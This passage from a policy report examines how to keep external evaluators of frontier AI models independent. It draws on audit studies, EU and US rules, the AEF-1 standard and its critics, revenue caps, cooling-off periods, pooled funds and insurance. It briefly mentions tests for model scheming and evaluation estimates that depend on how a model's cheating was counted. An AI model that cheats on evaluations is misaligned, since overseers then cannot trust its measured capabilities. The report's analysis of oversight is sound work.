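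The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so permanent differences between factories don't explain the result. The brands usually decided who would pay, and the company's managers said the choice didn't depend on a factory's record. But nobody re-inspected the factories, so the study measures how many violations auditors reported, not how many they missed.

### Training, experience and familiarity

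The factory study also gives some of the clearest evidence that expertise helps. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each additional course in audit skills that their best-trained member had taken. Four more courses were associated with an increase nearly as large as the drop in reported violations when the factory paid for the audit. The courses taught auditing skills, such as interpreting labour law and spotting falsified payrolls, rather than how to run a garment factory.

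More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. A postgraduate degree made no significant difference. The closest parallel in AI is practice at elicitation and reading transcripts, rather than general qualifications in machine learning. These results are consistent with the access claim's requirement for capable people. They provide little evidence for or against the builder claim, because the study didn't compare auditors who had managed factories with those who had not.

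By contrast, teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, even after the researchers allowed for the improvement that factories usually made between audits. Returning auditors may grow friendly with managers, or may look for the problems they found last time and overlook new ones. Embedded AI evaluators face both risks. Mixing newcomers with returning staff may not avoid the problem, because the study counted a team as familiar if it had even one returning member.

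Auditors found only slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, and the difference could have been chance. This is surprising given that staff at PIP hid the industrial silicone before every scheduled audit. A surprise visit probably matters most when the evidence is easy to move, and an auditor who knows how to find false payroll records may not need one.

### The value of a re-check

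A re-check deters leniency only if the auditor stands to lose enough from being caught. Let *G* be the auditor's gain from a false report, *q* the chance that someone re-checks it, and *F* the penalty if the re-check exposes it. If re-checks never make mistakes, a false report is worth *G* − *qF* more to the auditor than an honest one, so the auditor does better by reporting honestly when *F* is greater than *G*/*q*.

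Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing an audit properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring pollution at all. To make skipping the measurements unprofitable, the penalty would have to exceed 130,000 rupees if the chance of a re-check were 20%, and 520,000 rupees if it were 5%. The first figure is a little less than the fee for three audits under the new rules.

Re-checks can also be wrong. If a re-check rejects a false report with probability *d* and an honest one with probability *f*, a false report is worth *G* − *q*(*d* − *f*)*F* more than an honest one. The table sets *G* at 26,000 rupees and uses invented figures for the unreliable re-checks.

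| Chance of a re-check (*q*) | False reports condemned (*d*) | Honest reports condemned (*f*) | Penalty needed, in rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 130,000 |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 520,000 |
| 20% | 60% | 30% | about 433,000 |
| 100% | 60% | 30% | about 87,000 |

If re-checks are unreliable, the penalty needed when 20% of reports are re-checked more than triples. Re-checking every report would allow a smaller penalty, but honest auditors would then be penalized almost a third of the time. Many would presumably leave, or avoid findings that a checker might dispute.

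The Gujarat bonus was probably too small to make auditors report accurately on its own. The most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate, but an auditor could save 26,000 rupees by inventing readings. Auditors may also have feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme, although the researchers had announced no such penalty.

Re-checks are more likely to catch a dishonest auditor who has many clients. If an auditor files ten false reports and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance of at least one re-check is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For an evaluator that publishes two false reports a year, the chance is 36%. Frontier AI has few evaluations, so a scheme would need to re-check a much larger share of them to catch false reporting as reliably.

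### Which results carry over to frontier AI

Payment from a central pool would be the easiest part of the Gujarat package to copy, and proposals for pooled AI funding already exist. But the experiment's logic and the evidence from New York suggest that pooled pay would achieve much less if developers still chose their evaluators or could reward them in other ways.

Random assignment would be harder because AI evaluators specialise, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms with the same certification, filling in the same standard report. Drawing lots between Apollo Research and a biosecurity group for a test of scheming would make no sense. Assignment could work within a speciality that has several competent evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's affairs is expensive, as it is in frontier AI. The factory study suggests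 that such long relationships may also make evaluators somewhat less strict.

A developer would also have to accept the evaluator it was assigned. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, 26–36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. As long as access is voluntary, an AI developer could turn away an evaluator it expected to be strict.

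The hardest part to copy in AI is re-measurement. The colleges used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, at the same outlets and chimneys, so a large difference was good evidence of a false report. Two honest AI evaluators could easily disagree as widely as METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which varied with how METR counted cheating. A bonus for agreeing with the checker might reward evaluators for copying its methods and penalise an evaluator that found a danger the checker had missed.

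Companies buy carbon offsets from projects that claim to have reduced emissions. These claims are hard to audit because auditors have to judge how much carbon the world would have emitted without the project. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) describes research on 95 projects registered with Verra, the largest offset registry. Auditors had verified all of them, and two-thirds of the accredited auditors who worked on them failed to identify the flaws. The researchers chose these projects because earlier work had found them to be overstated, so the result doesn't show how often auditors fail in general. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) blames financial ties between participants in the market, but the difficulty of the judgement may also have contributed.

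AISI's runs on Zero Energy are relatively easy to re-check because they are cheap and either succeed or fail. A second team could repeat a random sample of them, which would reveal invented or selectively reported results. This would reveal a poor harness only if the second team were free to try a better one.

When evaluators judge a model's hidden tendencies, a second team could at least re-score a random sample of the transcripts without knowing which developer made the model or what the first team concluded. Payment would be a likely cause of disagreement if the teams differed mainly on models from developers that had paid the first team. If they disagreed equally about every developer's models, the difficulty of the judgement would be the more likely cause.

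## Rules and proposals for independent AI evaluators

AI evaluators have mostly had to rely on contracts and goodwill, whereas Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. The European Union and several American states have begun to write rules for AI evaluators. Evaluators have also written a standard for themselves, and researchers have proposed stricter rules modeled on financial auditing and insurance.

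### The European rule and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as people losing control of a model or using one to build a biological weapon. A voluntary Code of Practice offers developers one way to show compliance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes its main requirement, that signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to the signatories' own.

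According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, evaluators under the Code need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security protocols. The expertise can be academic or professional, so the Code doesn't adopt the builder claim. Developers should give evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's internal computations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

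A signatory does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it has already shown that the new model is comparably safe to an older model that either went on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025 or has passed the full risk assessment. The signatory must know the older model well, which the Code assumes if the signatory built it.

The second exception applies when the developer can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Without it, a shortage of evaluators could keep a useful model off the market, as a shortage of notified bodies threatened to do with medical devices. But it also gives developers a reason to search half-heartedly. Qualified evaluators might turn down a contract because it gave them only three days or let the developer redact anything it liked, and the developer could then say it had found nobody. The exception would be harder to abuse if developers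 had to publish the terms they had offered.

The Code's glossary, published by the European Commission (2025), defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or its affiliates and is free to reach its own conclusions. Whether an evaluator qualifies therefore depends largely on how "dependence" is interpreted. Accenture could argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic because Anthropic's fees are a tiny part of its revenue, even though the two companies run a consulting practice together. METR takes no fees from Anthropic but needs its permission to study the next model, so in one sense METR depends on Anthropic more than Accenture does.

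The Commission's AI Office, which checks whether developers comply with the Act, is developing a more precise test. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Participants responded positively, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, but suggested clarifying how the office would score financial and management independence. Scoring could also let strong expertise make up for weak independence, unless the office sets a minimum for each.

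According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the office selected participants for their record in evaluating models or their work on AI governance. Some of them may therefore have helped write the standard by which the office will judge them, though it would have been hard to write a good standard without them.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. A draft regulation would let the Commission require developers to disable logging during these tests, according to comments by the Future of Life Institute (2026). Without logs, a developer can't study the questions and prepare its next model for them. Technology might provide a similar guarantee. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) discusses an audit pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

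### American laws, bills and pledges

American proposals often refer to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of legislation.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028 |
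| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | Lets the state designate IVOs, but doesn't require anyone to use them |
| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law since April 2026 | Enables a state commission to study whether IVOs would work |
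| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence for IVOs independent of the AI industry |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would have the federal AI standards centre license most IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Would require large frontier developers to undergo an IVO assessment every six months |

Of the measures states have passed, only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo an audit. Qualified professionals must audit the developers' assessments of catastrophic risk. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that in many of these measures, states acknowledge a lack of standards for judging AI systems or the evaluators themselves. Illinois therefore has until 2028 to determine which auditors are qualified.

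Sources disagree about whether California's SB 813 became law and what it contains. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* states that the bill failed. It describes a version in which the attorney general would accredit private bodies, and developers that met those bodies' standards would gain protection from lawsuits. Kalkar and colleagues, writing later, list the bill as enacted. They describe a scheme run by a different state agency and do not mention protection from lawsuits.

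The federal bills would depend on an agency whose status is unsettled. The discussion draft gave most of the licensing to the American standards centre, and the FRONTIER AI Act would route licensing through the Commerce Department, which the centre is part of.

Developers have also made pledges to the White House, one of which OpenAI cited when it announced its pilot with outside assessors. A pledge can lead to an evaluation sooner than a statute can, but an outside evaluator that thinks a developer has broken its pledge has little recourse beyond public opinion.

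### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve research organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, which published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions and includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete. Two of its main conditions are that the developer has not exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest. The standard has no legal force, but Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio have begun to use it.

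On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on embedded evaluators. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further than AEF-1 in several respects. The table compares the five conditions with existing arrangements.

| The letter's condition | How a current arrangement compares |
|---|---|
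| Evaluators have no developer as owner and no other significant business with developers | Accenture and Anthropic run a consulting practice together |
| Each developer embeds several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree | OpenAI has admitted four organisations |
| Evaluators publish their findings, subject only to time-limited redactions on listed grounds | OpenAI bars Transluce from publishing results on models it uses only internally |
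| Developers don't retaliate, and funding is secure even after a harsh report | Developers can still refuse METR their next model |
| Access matches that of senior staff who do similar work, including candid private conversations | Apollo can speak freely only to approved OpenAI employees |

More than 200 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. The heads of Transluce, AVERI and several other evaluation groups also signed. They know from experience which contract terms cause trouble, but some of their organisations would gain work if every developer had to embed several evaluators.

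The redaction condition is probably the hardest to apply. The letter allows redactions for intellectual property or public safety, and Anthropic could have defended its redactions of METR's assessment on either ground. A time limit on redactions would help more, since training secrets lose their value as the methods become outdated.

### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the forum's members are too close to the industry to call themselves independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between billionaires who invest in AI companies, the charities they fund and the evaluators that those charities support. Staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, so he read it and published a second critique.

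AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well. PNAS, for example, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

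He gives two examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited on a METR report evaluating OpenAI, but his former job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI before he co-authored a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. Neither example shows that a past tie changed a finding, but a reader would reasonably want to know about such ties.

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR correctly answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, but went beyond the checklist by disclosing a team member's talks about a job. Under METR's own policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts could be read just as broadly. Bak-Coleman is still right that a checklist should include direct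 questions about the most common conflicts, because a hurried evaluator may answer only the questions listed.

He also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar an evaluator controlled by a competitor of the company under review. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines, where a member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations. The forum's September letter would go further. It says that frontier developers should not own embedded evaluators at all, but it doesn't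 specify how large a stake counts as ownership.

An evaluator has a less direct conflict of interest when its donors own shares in AI companies. AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose this, according to Bak-Coleman. He asks how people would react if charities funded by oil investors paid for the inspection of oil companies. The comparison is a good argument for disclosure but weaker evidence of bias, because many donors to AI safety support evaluators to expose the companies' failings, and METR's donors did not stop it from criticising Anthropic.

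Better disclosure can't relieve the pressure on METR and Apollo to preserve future access, because their need for developers' permission for the next assessment is already well known. Only someone other than the developer could relieve it, such as a regulator with the power to order access. The other gaps would be easy to close. Disclosures under AEF-1 could cover the past four years, pending job offers and donors' holdings, and no evaluator would lose a specialist as a result.

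### Rules borrowed from financial auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, proposes rules that would exclude some people from auditing roles as well as inform readers. Lead auditors could own no equity in the companies, which would remove the most direct financial reason to protect them. People who had recently worked for a developer could contribute as subcontractors but not lead the audit. The rules would limit how much revenue an auditor could earn from one client, so that it could afford to lose any client. The paper also supports cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction.

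The equity ban applies only to the lead, so an organisation needs just one senior person without shares for each audit. This weakens the objection that the ban excludes the people who know the companies best. Early employees may hold shares that they can't yet sell, and some could give up a lot of money to work as auditors.

Subcontracting is harder to police. If the only member of the team who understands a new training method is a subcontractor who used to be a researcher at OpenAI, the lead auditor will sign the report but may have no way to check what the subcontractor says. TÜV Rheinland's use of its French affiliate at PIP raised a related problem. A second specialist from another company could review the subcontractor's work, if one is available.

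The paper proposes a non-profit to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms. The government would have final approval of the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. But it would have to recruit people able to judge a frontier audit from the same small field as the auditors. With only a few audits a year, it could also take a long time to tell a lenient auditor from one with careful clients.

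The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits. At the first, which roughly matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally. For the leading developers, it recommends the second as an early goal, with the auditor getting deeper access and relying less on the company's word. Readers could use an audit's level to judge how much it could have missed, which they couldn't do from a simple pass.

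The proposal also has backers with a stake in the outcome. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if audits became compulsory. Brundage's institute, AVERI, endorsed the Illinois bill. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, and current and former employees of frontier developers. Brundage describes these employees as "people who know where the bodies are buried", but they may also own shares in the developers.

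### A revenue cap for a firm with three clients

British rules for financial auditors limit the share of a firm's fee income that can come from any one client to 10% if the client is listed and 15% if it is not. A small firm that audited three frontier developers for $2 million a year each, and had no other income, would get a third of its revenue from each client, which is above either limit.

If *f* is the fee from one client and *c* is the cap, the firm needs total revenue of at least *f*/*c*.

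| Cap | Total revenue needed | Revenue needed from other work | Clients needed if all pay the same and the firm does nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $14 million | 10 |
| 15% | $13.3 million | $7.3 million | 7 |

The firm would have to more than double its revenue to meet the looser cap and more than triple it to meet the stricter one, without earning any more from the three developers. Lowering its fees would reduce each client's share of that revenue only if the firm had other income.

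A specialist firm could look for more frontier clients, but there are few. The chairs who drafted the EU Code assumed that its safety chapter would cover about 5 to 15 developers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under a 10% cap, a specialist firm would need ten of them as clients. If there were fifteen developers and each hired one auditor, only one such firm could exist. More could exist if each developer hired several auditors, as the forum's letter recommends.

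The firm could instead meet the cap by advising banks and hospitals on using AI, but it would then have a commercial interest in those customers continuing to buy the models it audits. It could also merge with a large consultancy. Accenture, with about $70 billion in revenue, could receive nearly $7 billion a year from Anthropic before reaching 10%. Accenture would therefore meet the cap despite its consulting practice with Anthropic, while a small firm that only does audits would not.

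Regulators could avoid some of these problems by starting with a higher cap and lowering it as the market grows, or by excluding money that reaches the auditor through a common fund. They could also apply the cap to the unit that does the work, so Faculty would have to meet it separately from the rest of Accenture. METR's assessments are free, so they would meet any version of the cap.

### Two years away from a former employer

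The downside of a cooling-off period depends on what work people can't do during it. Suppose 300 specialists worldwide could lead part of a frontier evaluation. Three developers employ 180 of them, and outside evaluators employ the other 120. Each year, 20 move from a developer to an evaluator.

At any time, 40 of the evaluators' 120 specialists will have arrived from a developer within the past two years. If the rule barred them from working on any frontier model, evaluators would lose a third of their specialists. If it barred them only from working on their former employer's models, and they had come in equal numbers from the three developers, about 13 would be unavailable for any one developer's evaluation, leaving about 107 who could do it.

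Shortages could be more severe in small specialities than on average. Perhaps only a dozen of the 120 know how to test for scheming, and five of them recently left the same developer. Seven would remain to test that developer's models, before allowing for other commitments. The excluded five would also best understand how the developer trained its models, and after two years much of their knowledge would be out of date. Notified bodies, which certify medical devices, already impose a three-year ban of this narrower kind, but devices such as hip implants change more slowly than language models.

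A rule that made evaluators wait two years before joining a developer they had assessed would be more expensive than one for people moving the other way. An evaluator who had assessed all five developers METR has worked with could not join any of them during that time, which might put talented researchers off evaluation altogether. A public fund could pay people while they waited. If ten evaluators left each year and each received $300,000 a year for two years, the fund would cost about $6 million a year. That is affordable compared with what METR recently raised, and the scheme would address the conflict of interest created by hoping for a job at a developer, which disclosure forms tend to miss.

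### Licensed private verifiers

The American bills on IVOs build on an idea that the non-profit Fathom has promoted. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed organisations compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them. Developers opt in to gain a trusted certificate and more legal certainty. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency does and can update their methods faster.

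Licensing verifiers is meant to address incompetence and, by separating the tester from the builder, the conflict of interest in a company judging itself. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written by a member of Fathom in the Washington Examiner, compares verification to a crash test. An article in Fortune made a similar argument for the FRONTIER AI Act, noting that Boeing isn't the only entity that decides whether its planes are ready to fly. But the FAA approved the 737 MAX without understanding its MCAS flight-control software, so a government that licenses verifiers would need enough expertise of its own to notice when they were wrong.

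The most serious objection is that developers would typically still choose and pay their verifiers. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this gives verifiers a reason to relax their standards, and the Gujarat results support that argument. Competition among licensed bodies could make the problem worse. A regulator could assign the verifier instead, but the developer could then no longer choose a specialist it trusts with its secrets.

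A developer has much more to gain from a lenient verifier if certification shields it from lawsuits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Connecticut's more cautious pilot would let certification help a company in court without fully shielding it.

Kalkar and colleagues worry instead that a certificate will seem to cover more than the verifier examined. They would limit each finding to a particular version of a system and a stated use. A model might need no outside check to draft emails but need one to screen job applicants. These limits would make certificates more accurate, but someone would have to renew the certificates whenever a developer changed the model.

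### A common fund

A pooled fund is meant to address the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own evaluators. Tech Policy Press published a plan under which frontier developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

But the Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers. If its members choose the fund's manager and can stop contributing, they may give less the year after an evaluator embarrasses several of them. A compulsory levy, with a manager whom developers can't dismiss, would protect evaluators' independence much better. It would need legislation, though, and the fund still couldn't make a developer open its systems.

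The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one institution handle both accreditation and funding. An evaluator would have to prove its skill before receiving money, so the fund would be less likely to support honest but incompetent work. But the same institution would decide both who could evaluate frontier models and who got paid for it. If developers, or people from one school of thought about AI risk, gained control of it, dissenting evaluators would have nowhere else to seek accreditation or funding.

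### Insurance in place of hired auditors

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to look for problems and charge more for unsafe practices. The first classification societies worked for marine insurers for much the same reason.

An insurer can also benefit from safety measures that no single customer would pay for. In an example from the Institute for Law & AI, a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, a benefit that the owner ignores but that matters to an insurer covering the whole street. Insurers would still need skilled evaluators, and could hire METR or a similar organisation. The evaluator would then work for a client that wanted to know about the risks before accepting them.

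CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains why insurers may not be ready for this. They can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist, so they struggle to set a fair price. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. This objection mainly concerns businesses that use AI. For frontier developers, a law could remove part of the difficulty by requiring them to open their records to their insurers.

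Very large losses pose a harder problem because the insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. A $2 million evaluation that halved the risk would save society an expected $50 million a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it. The losses from the Prestige likewise exceeded the limit on what the owner's insurer had to pay. Lawmakers could set a higher minimum for AI developers' cover, but no insurer could promise to pay for the worst catastrophes that evaluators are trying to prevent.
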